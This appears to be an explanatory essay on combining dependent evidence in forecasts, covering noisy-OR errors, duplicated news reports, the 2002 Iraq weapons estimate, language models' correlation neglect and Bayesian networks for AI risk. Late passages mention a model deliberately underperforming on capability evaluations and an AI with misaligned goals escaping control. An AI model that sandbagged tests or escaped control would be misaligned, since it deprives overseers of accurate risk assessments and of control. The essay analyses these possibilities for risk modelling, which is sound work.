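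Overlap also makes it hard to say how much a single link contributes. *Reliability Maximization in Uncertain Graphs* (Ke, Khan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a start s, a goal t and two nodes between them, A and B. Links A–B and A–t already exist, each with probability 0.5, and a planner can add links with probability 0.7 between s and A, s and B, or B and t. The best single addition is s–A, which raises the probability of reaching t from 0 to 0.35. But the best pair is s–B and B–t, which gives 0.54, while no pair containing s–A gives more than 0.47. So the most important single obstacle may not be one of the best two to remove.

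For larger graphs, ProbLog stores the chains in a *binary decision diagram*, a tree of yes-or-no questions about the links, with identical branches merged. Kimmig and colleagues report that this handles tens of thousands of chains, compared with about ten for a system based on inclusion and exclusion. ProbLog can also stop early and give a range for the probability. The lower bound counts only the chains found so far, and the upper bound also counts every unfinished chain as if its remaining links were certain.

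They tested these methods on Biomine, the biological database mentioned earlier, using three genes connected to Alzheimer's disease. In an extract with only 144 links, one pair of genes had 155,695 chains between them. The best chain had a probability of 0.05, while the exact combined probability was 0.11. In an extract with 11,532 links, exact calculation was no longer feasible. The best 1,024 chains between another pair gave 0.70 there, but sampling gave about 0.77, so those chains left out a noticeable part of the total.

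### Why the error changes direction

Positive dependence makes a product along one chain too low and a noisy-OR over several chains too high. A and B are positively dependent when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). If they are two links that must both work, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance of success because the links tend to work together. If they are two chains and either is enough, the noisy-OR overestimates the chance of success because it ignores their tendency to fail together. Inclusion-exclusion subtracts P(A and B) from P(A) + P(B), but the noisy-OR subtracts only the smaller P(A) × P(B).

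The four-stage forecast described earlier, in which every stage depends on one trend, shows both effects.

| | Treating stages as independent | Allowing for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| All four succeed | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| At least one succeeds | 0.998 | 0.955 |

The error in the second row looks small, but the chance that all four fail is 4.5%, not 0.16%.

If the links are independent, noisy-OR over chains that share links is either correct or too high. Feng and colleagues use Harris's inequality, a 1960 result that rules out negative dependence between events that stay true when more links start working. It applies here because a working chain still works when more links do.

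A forecast that combines several chains of several links can contain both errors, and they partly cancel. Suppose two chains share no links, but every link depends on the trend in the same way as the four stages do. With two links in each chain, multiplying along the chains and then using noisy-OR gives 0.87, but the correct probability is 0.80. With four links in each, the same method gives 0.65, but the correct probability is 0.73. In the longer chains, the error from multiplying, which lowers the estimate, is larger than the error from noisy-OR, which raises it. A forecaster who knows only that the links share a cause therefore can't tell whether the final number is too high or too low.

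Competition between routes can reverse the noisy-OR error, making the estimate too low. If the developer has enough computing power for only one of two methods, at most one can succeed. Two chains with a probability of 0.4 each then have a combined probability of 0.8, compared with 0.64 from noisy-OR.

### Claims that can be true when no chain works

All these calculations treat the claim as false when every chain fails. That is reasonable when the chains are routes to an outcome and the list of routes is complete. For example, if the two methods are the only ways to get the ability, the developer won't have it if both fail. A forecaster who suspects that some routes are missing can add one more link straight to the claim for them. Giving that link an independent probability of 0.1 raises the data-centre answer from 0.48 to 1 − 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.53.

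Items of evidence fit this reading less well. A claim can be true even if every news story that supports it is mistaken. An extra link for other routes can allow for this, but it can't represent evidence *against* a claim. In the first benchmark example, a failure would have lowered the probability from 0.3 to about 0.10. In a graph of routes, the failure only removes the chain through that benchmark and leaves the probabilities of the other chains unchanged.

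Adding chains to such a graph can never lower the combined probability, so enough weak chains can make almost anything look certain. One hundred separate chains with a probability of 0.03 each give 0.95. When Kimmig and colleagues ran ProbLog on all of Biomine, which has about six million links, the probability of a connection was almost 1 for all three pairs of genes, though the best single chains had probabilities of only 0.11 to 0.59. The probabilities on Biomine's links are also partly a matter of judgement. Each is the product of scores for reliability, relevance and rarity, as Kimmig, Galbrun and colleagues explain in *Patterns and Logic for Reasoning with Networks*. A program that keeps adding mildly favourable stories about an AI model could reach near-certainty in the same way. Likelihood ratios avoid this, since uninformative stories leave the odds unchanged.

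## Several reports that come from one source

A forecaster who uses likelihood ratios can still go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.3 to a new model having a certain capability. The developer announces the capability with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it isn't. Each news outlet reports an announcement with probability 0.9 if the developer made one and 0.1 if it didn't. The outlets make their mistakes independently and know nothing about the model beyond the announcement.

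A single report has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the capability is real, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2.85, which raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.55. A forecaster who treats a second report as independent multiplies by 2.85 again and reaches 0.78. But both reports depend on whether there was an announcement, so the correct calculation averages over the two possibilities:

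P(both reports | real) = 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.65

P(both reports | not real) = 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17

Together, the two reports have a likelihood ratio of 3.82, which gives a probability of 0.62. After the first report, the forecaster is already 85% sure that the developer made an announcement, so the second report has a ratio of only 1.34.

| Reports | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Probability if treated as independent |
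|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3.82 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

The correct ratio never exceeds 4, because that is the ratio for the announcement itself (0.8 / 0.2). Reports can only make the forecaster surer that the announcement happened, and even someone who watched it live would reach only 0.63. Let x be the probability of the reports if there was an announcement and y their probability if there wasn't. The ratio is then (0.8x + 0.2y) / (0.2x + 0.8y), which is 4 when y is zero and lower otherwise.

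The number of stories therefore matters much less than the probability that the developer would announce a capability its model lacks. If that probability were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling on the ratio would drop to 2, and the forecaster's probability could not rise above 0.46. In the original example, an outside test with its own ratio of 4 would raise the probability to 0.87, which is higher than any number of further news stories could raise it.

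Outlets also often copy each other. If one news agency wrote the story and nine papers reprinted it, the ten reports count as one piece of evidence, and the correct probability is 0.55. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many of the matching articles were outside it.

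### The effective number of sources

Many reports are numbers, such as estimates of the longest task a model can finish, rather than yes-or-no statements. Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent estimates carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, each of n estimates is the true value plus an error with mean zero and variance s², and any two errors have correlation r.

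The sum of the errors has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², because there are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent estimates has variance s² / k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit |
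|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If every pair of sources has correlation r, the sources together are worth at most 1/r independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Clemen and Winkler warn that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

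The r in this formula is the correlation of the errors, not of the estimates. Suppose two evaluators each score many models. The models' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. Even if the errors are independent, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, because both evaluators are measuring the same differences between models. Putting 0.9 into the formula gives 1.05 effective sources when the correct answer is 2. A forecaster can make the same mistake with correlations between benchmark scores. To estimate r, a forecaster needs past cases where the true value later became known, so that the errors can be calculated.

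The formula can overstate how many independent reports a set of yes-or-no reports is worth. In the announcement example, each report is right 74% of the time and the errors have a correlation of 0.53, so the formula allows up to 1.88 independent reports. But the ceiling of 4 equals 2.85 (0.74/0.26) to the power 1.33, so any number of agreeing reports is worth at most 1.33 independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, found a smaller gap for three agreeing reports that are each right 65% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3. These are worth 1.70 independent reports, compared with 1.88 by the formula.

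When two correlated estimates differ in accuracy, the best combined estimate can fall outside their range. Suppose a careful evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 hour, a careless evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 hours, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The most accurate combination gives the careful evaluator a weight of 4/3 and the careless one a weight of −1/3. If the careful evaluator reports 20 hours and the careless one reports 23, the best estimate is 19. The careless evaluator tends to err in the same direction as the careful one, but further, so a much higher number from the careless evaluator suggests that both are too high. If the correlation were 0.4, the best estimate would be 20.2. Few forecasters know the correlation well enough to trust a negative weight, and Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent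 Information Sources*, likewise found that the combined result is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies wrote with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed the country had mobile factories for making them. Investigators found no such factories after the invasion. In its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), a presidential commission traced the mistake to an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had supplied nearly all the evidence for the factories and had made it up.

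A foreign intelligence service interviewed Curveball and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency did not try to check whether he was truthful, because it thought that was the analysts' job. The estimate cited several sources for its judgement, but the three people besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. One of them took back his story in 2003. The agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The commission noticed a similar problem in the President's daily briefings, where a "daily drumbeat" of reports seemed to confirm a claim even if they all came from one source.

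Curveball's account, like the developer's announcement, was the single source behind many reports. A hundred reports could establish what he said, but together they could be no stronger evidence for his claims than the account itself. A long account at least gives analysts more to check. Curveball's technical detail impressed CIA analysts, but satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used. The analysts discounted this evidence, partly because they supposed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

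The commission also criticised *layering*, which means building one judgement on another without carrying the earlier uncertainty forward. The estimate put Iraq's chemical weapons at up to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the previous year. Analysts based the total largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its production capacity. They inferred the recent growth from satellite images of lorries at ammunition depots, which they thought were moving chemical weapons. The lorries were probably ordinary military traffic.

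Layering is the best-guess strategy described earlier, applied across several documents. If analysts are only 70% sure that the traffic is chemical but treat it as settled when they judge the stockpile, the next analysts will start from a conclusion that leaves out that doubt.

Curveball's story influenced the chemical estimate too. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. They changed course because they thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well. The biological and chemical judgements then appeared to support each other, although both relied partly on Curveball.

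Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002, and analysts who didn't know this took the additional images as a sign of increased activity.

Repetition was only part of the problem, because the agencies also discounted evidence against their starting assumption that Iraq was still hiding weapons. The commission considered that assumption reasonable given Iraq's history. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people for the committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). According to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), the committee concluded that the estimate's findings went beyond the underlying reports or had no support in them.

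### Whether people and language models discount repetition

Economists call the general mistake *correlation neglect*, which Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied in a 2019 paper. In the same year, the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil described an "illusion of consensus", in which people fail to distinguish real agreement among sources from repetition of a single source. Shao and colleagues cite both papers as background to the common practice of instructing language models to count each source only once.

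Small language models are much more likely to accept a claim when they see copies of the same report. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to use. With one news report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reprints from different outlets, Llama accepted 71% and phi4 accepted 90%. The models accepted true claims about invented people at about the same rates, so the copies increased acceptance without improving accuracy. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%, which suggests that a variety of outlet names matters as much as repetition.

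Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three copies without the note, and none with it. Schuster's *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 open-weight models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but that repeating information from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

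Stronger models can identify a shared source and still count its evidence twice. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a paper on a drug trial, then either a later paper on the same trial or a paper on a different trial. The model correctly identified the independent paper in all ten attempts for each of three drugs. But when asked in a separate conversation to weigh the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts for each drug. In two further cases, telling the model to group papers by trial cut this error from four attempts in five to none. Five medical topics are a small sample, and repeated attempts at one topic are dependent.

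In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured how often a model's choice changed when they varied whether reports came from one original observation or several. The effect was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 55 for Claude Opus 4.7 and less than 1 for GPT-6 Sol. However, the questions had no single correct answer, and GPT-6 Sol's choices followed the sources' track records completely, so other factors may have had little chance to affect them.

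Shao and colleagues could measure the size of the error because their problems had exact answers. Each of the 2,976 problems had two sources with three reports each, and the prompt stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence. When three reports were certain to match, and so should have counted as one, it counted them as 2.9.

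The best models can therefore do the arithmetic when given the dependence, but a forecaster reading the news rarely has it. A follow-up used 998 of the problems and described the dependence only in words. Opus matched the full-information answer on 319 of them and Sol on 435. Some mismatch was unavoidable because the models no longer had all the numbers used to calculate that answer.

A false report is also more persuasive when it fits what the reader already suspects, as Curveball's did. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that a model adopts a source's errors more often when those errors match answers already plausible to it.

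### Forecasters who know different things

If forecasters agree but each knows something the others don't, their combined probability should be further from the starting probability than their average is. Suppose two forecasters start from 0.3 and each has two independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each reaches 0.63, so their average is also 0.63. The correct combined probability depends on how many of the clues they share.

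| Clues in common | Different clues in total | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.87 |

If the two forecasters share both clues, the second adds nothing, but if they share none, averaging their forecasts wastes half the evidence. *Extremizing* means moving the average further from the middle to make up for this. The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues have justified it with models of *partial information*, in which forecasters disagree because each sees a different part of the evidence. Forecasters in the models behind the effective number of sources instead disagree because each makes errors about the same quantity. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen 1987) covers cases where experts share some but not all of their information.

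With separate evidence and a common starting point, the exact rule for two forecasters is:

combined odds = starting odds × (odds 1 / starting odds) × (odds 2 / starting odds)

The rule moves the result away from the starting probability, not necessarily away from 0.5. Suppose the starting probability is 0.1 and both forecasters say 0.4. Each has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, so the combined odds are 1/9 × 36 = 4 and the probability is 0.8. A common shortcut multiplies the log-odds of the average forecast by a number greater than one. Here, a factor of 2 would wrongly lower the probability from 0.4 to 0.31.

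How much to extremize therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Outsiders who forecast AI capabilities mostly rely on the same benchmark scores and company statements, so their agreement probably justifies little extremizing. Agreement between researchers at two rival companies, each with its own unpublished results, would justify more.

Ten runs of one language model are more like ten readings of the same evidence than ten independent reports. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaged ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster on each question and improved its Brier score by 6.6%. This shows that averaging removes some random error, but not whether extremizing would have helped.

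### Tracing reports to their origin

To find out how much two reports overlap, a forecaster has to look at where each got its information:

1. Follow each report back to the earliest document, dataset or person it relies on. Agency credits, links, and identical phrases or mistakes all help.
2. Group the reports that have the same origin.
3. Look for anything a report adds, such as a new interview or a separate test.
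4. Estimate one likelihood ratio for each origin, plus one for each real addition given that origin. Multiply across origins only after checking that they don't share a source further back.

In the Anthropic case, the press stories relied on METR, which used test scores kept by Anthropic. Ord and dprkay used the same scores, so their broad agreement that progress sped up is a check on METR's method, but not on whether the scores track real ability.

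Krishna and colleagues note that the *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of a study and keep the useful information from each. Developers of AI search tools are also beginning to distinguish multiple reports from independent evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes grading instructions for checking whether an answer has at least two sources and, separately, whether those sources are independent.

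Software can find plain copies. Metales and colleagues used a detector that compares overlapping five-word sequences, and it caught 92% of reprints that had been shortened and stripped of credits. It caught none of the articles that language models had reworded. A test that looks for new names in the later article separated these rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of the stories that journalists had derived from a common source. As AI rewriting spreads, text matching will become less useful for tracing where a story came from.

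Throwing away all but one report from each origin can also lose information. Shao and colleagues calculated how far three simple rules fall from the correct probability in their problems, as an average squared distance:

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Keep only each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
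| Give each source one vote, by majority | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

Keeping only the earliest report is worse than counting every report when the dependence between them is weak. Giving each source one vote is the best of the three methods at every level of dependence above zero in the table. Telling Opus and Sol to keep only the earliest report also made them less accurate wherever reports were not perfect copies, because both models followed the instruction exactly.

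Sometimes a forecaster can't tell whether two reports share a source. Suppose two outlets report a capability, each is right 74% of the time, and there is an even chance that one copied the other. The claim is 78% likely to be true if they worked separately and 55% likely if one copied. The correct combined estimate is 63%, below the midpoint of 66%, because agreement makes copying more likely. If the claim is false, both outlets would get it wrong only 7% of the time working separately, but 26% of the time if one copied the other. Two matching false reports therefore have a 79% chance of involving copying, up from the initial 50%.

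## Bayesian networks that represent shared causes

Averaging over whether a developer made an announcement, or over whether a trend holds, deals with one shared cause at a time. A *Bayesian network* can deal with many at once by giving each shared cause its own node. It is a graph of arrows without cycles, and every node has a table with its probability for each combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has a single prior probability. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of states:

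P(X1, X2, ..., Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × P(X2 | parents of X2) × ... × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

This *factorization* is the chain rule with each node conditioned only on its parents. Every arrow the builder leaves out is therefore an independence assumption.

### Two public scores and possible contamination

Suppose a new model has high scores on two public benchmarks. It may have the capability that they are meant to test, or it may have seen the questions during training, a problem known as *contamination*. The network has five nodes:

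| Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | None | 0.3 |
| Contamination | None | 0.4 |
| High score on public benchmark 1 | Capability, contamination | 0.9 if either or both are present, 0.1 if neither is |
| High score on public benchmark 2 | Capability, contamination | The same |
| High score on fresh tasks | Capability | 0.85 if present, 0.1 if not |

The simplest way to use the network is *enumeration*, which means calculating the probability of every combination that fits the evidence. Here, capability and contamination have four combinations. The prior column shows the product of the separate probabilities of capability and contamination, and the other columns show that product multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence.

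| Capability | Contamination | Prior | And two high public scores | And a low fresh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.12 | 0.0972 | 0.0146 |
| Yes | No | 0.18 | 0.1458 | 0.0219 |
| No | Yes | 0.28 | 0.2268 | 0.2041 |
| No | No | 0.42 | 0.0042 | 0.0038 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **0.4740** | **0.2444** |

After two high public scores, the probability of the capability is (0.0972 + 0.1458) / 0.4740 = 0.51, and the probability of contamination is 0.68. The likelihood ratio for the pair of scores is 2.45. An incapable model gets a high score on one benchmark with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so the ratio for a single score is 0.9 / 0.42 = 2.14. A forecaster who treats the scores as independent squares this to get 4.6, which puts the probability of the capability at 0.66. The first score raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.48, and the second adds only 0.03. Even a hundred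 high public scores couldn't raise it above 0.52, because a contaminated model is just as likely to score high without the capability as with it.

A low score on the fresh tasks cuts the probability of the capability to 0.15 and raises the probability of contamination from 0.68 to 0.90, because if ability didn't produce the public scores, contamination probably did. A high fresh score raises the probability of the capability to 0.90 and lowers that of contamination to 0.46. This is called *explaining away*. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) describes it as a competition between unlikely causes, in which the smallest set that explains the effects tends to win.

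The network also helps a forecaster decide what to test next. A third public benchmark would leave the probability of the capability between 0.48 and 0.52 whatever the result, while the fresh tasks would move it to 0.15 or 0.90. But all these probabilities depend on the prior for contamination, which outsiders can usually only guess. After two high public scores, the probability of the capability is 0.51 if that prior is 0.4, 0.79 if it is 0.1, and 0.35 if it is 0.8.

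### Reading independence off the graph

Three patterns of arrows determine which nodes carry information about which others:

- In a chain, A → B → C, knowing B screens off A from C.
- With a common cause, A ← B → C, the same holds, as with two newspaper reports of one announcement.
- With a common effect, A → B ← C, it is the other way round. A and C are independent until someone learns B, or learns something that B influences.

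Two nodes are independent, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked by one of these patterns. In the example, capability and contamination are connected only through common effects, so they start out independent. They become dependent once a public score is known, which is why a test on fresh tasks can provide evidence about contamination. Capability and contamination both affect the two public scores. Knowing only whether the model is capable leaves the path through contamination open, so multiplying the two scores' likelihood ratios is wrong.

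The common-effect pattern also creates misleading correlations in data. Suppose a journalist writes only about models that score high on both public benchmarks. Among these, 40% of the capable models are contaminated, compared with 98% of the incapable ones. Contamination would look like a sign of low ability, although the two are independent across all models.

A chain and a common cause imply the same independence between A and C, so data on the three nodes alone can't show which way the arrows run. Drawing arrows from cause to effect usually makes the tables easier to fill in, and the direction matters for predicting the effect of an intervention. It doesn't change the probabilities calculated from evidence, as long as the tables describe the same joint distribution.

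### Exact answers and messages that go round in circles

The number of cases to enumerate doubles with every extra true-or-false node. *Variable elimination* reduces the work by averaging out one node at a time. In the example, averaging over contamination first leaves two numbers, the probability of two high public scores for a capable model (0.81) and for an incapable one (0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33). The forecaster can then add any number of fresh tests without considering contamination again. The method works well when each step involves only a few nodes, but the computation can grow exponentially when the nodes are densely connected.

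Another approach is to condition on enough nodes to break every loop, as with the data centre that two routes shared. According to *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012), finding the smallest such set of nodes is NP-hard. The main alternative, grouping nodes into clusters that form a tree, can be extremely slow for dense networks.

*Belief propagation*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised in the 1980s, is much faster. Each node sends each neighbour a message that summarises the evidence from all its *other* neighbours. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) explains that if the message included the neighbour's own evidence, the neighbour would count that evidence twice. Leaving it out makes the answers exact on a graph without loops, but in a graph with loops the evidence can still return by another route. *Understanding the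 Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) gives an example in which adding one link lets a node's own belief return to it by a different path and be treated as new evidence.

The contamination network has such a loop, running from capability through one public score to contamination and back through the other. If both scores are high, belief propagation gives 0.75 for contamination and 0.52 for capability, while the exact answers are 0.68 and 0.51. These errors are small, and *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013) notes that with a single loop the messages always settle unless all the probabilities are 0 or 1. The method also works very well for decoding error-correcting codes, whose graphs have many loops. But the messages aren't guaranteed to settle in loopy graphs in general, and a forecaster whose network has a few dozen nodes can usually use an exact method or random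 sampling instead.

### Large tables and unlisted causes

Filling in the probability tables is often harder than the calculation. A true-or-false node with ten true-or-false parents needs 1,024 probabilities, and few experts could estimate them all sensibly. Noisy-OR, which can also combine chains, needs only one number p for each cause, the probability that it produces the effect on its own. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) describes a matching *noisy-AND* for effects that need all their causes.

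Like the extra link for missing routes in a graph of chains, a *leak* term covers causes that aren't on the list:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × the product of (1 − p) over the causes that are present

*Modelling Assessment Rubrics through Bayesian Networks* (2022) uses networks to infer students' skills from their answers. The leak is the chance that a student with none of the skills guesses the right answer, which would be 1/4 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

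Setting the leak to zero can make a forecaster far too confident. Suppose a model has one high public score and an audit rules out contamination. With the original table's leak of 0.1, the probability that the model has the capability is 0.79. With a leak of zero, it would be 1, because nothing else could have produced the score.

Noisy-OR greatly reduces the number of probabilities that a large network needs. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013) describes a medical network built in the 1990s that used a version of noisy-OR with several levels of severity. A node with four levels and five four-level parents would need 3,072 probabilities in a full table, but only 60 with this method. The whole network had 448 nodes and needed just over 560 assessed probabilities.

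Noisy-OR assumes that whether each cause works doesn't depend on the others. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* objects that parents seldom act independently in the networks its methods are meant for. For example, good planning and good coding may each be useless for a week-long project without the other. The contamination example doesn't quite fit noisy-OR, which would give a model with both causes a 0.99 chance of a high score instead of 0.9. The mismatch hardly matters there, because it only changes the answer from 0.51 to 0.53.

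### When the graph is wrong

A missing arrow can distort a forecast more than an inaccurate probability can. Suppose the "fresh" tasks had also leaked, so that contamination makes a high score on them just as likely as the capability does. A high score on the fresh tasks then leaves the probability of the capability at 0.52. A forecaster whose network has no arrow from contamination to the fresh tasks will report 0.90, with no sign of the error in the calculation.

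Leaving out a node is sometimes harmless. Pradhan and colleagues' software lets users work on part of the medical network by moving the removed causes into the leak. Doing this with contamination raises the chance that an incapable model scores high from 0.1 to 0.42, which is correct for one benchmark. With two benchmarks, it treats contamination as separate for each, and the answer goes back to 0.66. So a builder can safely average out a cause that affects one node but needs to keep a separate node for any cause that affects several.

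### SaferAI's risk models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), by researchers at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, presents a method for using benchmark results to estimate harm. It describes each scenario by four quantities: how many people or groups attempt something harmful, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Expected annual harm is the product of the four. The method uses a Bayesian network to break the probability of success into steps.

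There is little data on how a benchmark score changes any of these quantities, so the researchers ask experts to estimate the effect. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty, choose about five, and ask what each quantity would be if a given task were the hardest that an available model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. In the network, the benchmark result is a node with arrows to the steps, so a stronger model raises the probability of many of the steps at once.

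Three kinds of gate combine the parts of a step:

| Gate | Meaning | Result for two parts with probability 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both parts must succeed | 0.16 |
| OR | Either part is enough, and the actor can try both | 0.64 |
| CHOICE | Either part is enough, but the actor can try only one | 0.40 |

The numbers are based on the assumption that the two parts are independent. When routes share a node, Murray and colleagues calculate that node's probability directly instead of combining the totals for whole routes. This avoids the error that comes from applying noisy-OR to overlapping chains. When several steps have a common cause, such as the actor's skill, they recommend adding a parent node for it. They mention copulas, which link probabilities without specifying a cause, but don't use them.

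The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios. Experts estimated the probability of success at each step, given success at the previous step and the benchmark result. Murray and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to conditioning on success at *all* earlier steps, because an attempt that fails at any step fails altogether. That is right if no step can succeed unless every earlier one has. Otherwise, multiplying the estimates can give the wrong probability, as it did in the four-stage forecast. Sharing the benchmark node accounts for some of the dependence between steps, and experts who imagine an attempt that has gone well so far will account for more. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the network can't be used to answer every question about how success at one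 step bears on another.

Nine human experts estimated one scenario, each giving about 50 estimates with reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented expert personalities. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of unbounded quantities, such as the number of actors, were often lower, by up to 70%. If three quantities that are multiplied together are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more.

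The models' risk estimates with the AI systems of autumn 2025 were higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still for a system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used. The apparent fall in the other two scenarios is partly due to the shape of the estimates. The original estimates had long tails, and the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the results for 2025 systems are more than a year old.

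Several of their simplifications lower the estimates. They set the leak to zero but don't claim to have listed every route to success. They also ignore the covariance between the number of actors and the probability of success, though more people will probably try something that works more often. Suppose 100 attempts with a success rate of 0.1 and 300 attempts with a rate of 0.3 are equally likely. Multiplying the averages gives 200 × 0.2 = 40 successes, but the correct expectation is (10 + 90) / 2 = 50. Treating alternative routes as independent, however, can make the estimates too high.

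The largest missing cause may be the testing. Evaluators may fail to bring out a model's full ability, either because they make too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms, and every scenario would then underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that a node for this possibility would matter more than any other parameter. Adding scenarios doesn't protect against this error, since they all take their inputs from the same kind of evaluation.

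In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to decide when a system's cyber risk has become intolerable. They argue that companies' existing thresholds rely too much on capability tests, and that a network could combine test results with evidence about how people use AI.

### Pilditch's network for AI catastrophe

Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, thought forecasts like Carlsmith's oversimplify the structure of the problem. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Pilditch's entry for a prize from the grant-maker Future Fund, replaces the single chain with a network of 11 true-or-false nodes. The network's outline comes from criminal law. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned AI would need a motive, the means and an opportunity. It would also have to exist, and people's incentives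 affect whether they build and deploy it.

Five nodes have no parents, and these are their central values for 2070:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such an AI is feasible and affordable | 65% |
| A workable design exists | 65% |
| The people deploying it can't recognise its dangerous features | 50% |
| They don't understand the surrounding system well enough to notice misuse | 40% |
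| That system gives an AI the levers to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

The node for a workable design is a parent of four others, all necessary for the catastrophe: misaligned goals, escape from control, sufficient power, and a successful build. If all four hold, the probability of catastrophe is 95% when people have an incentive to deploy the system and 10% when they don't. The 10% allows for accidents, deception and reckless actors.

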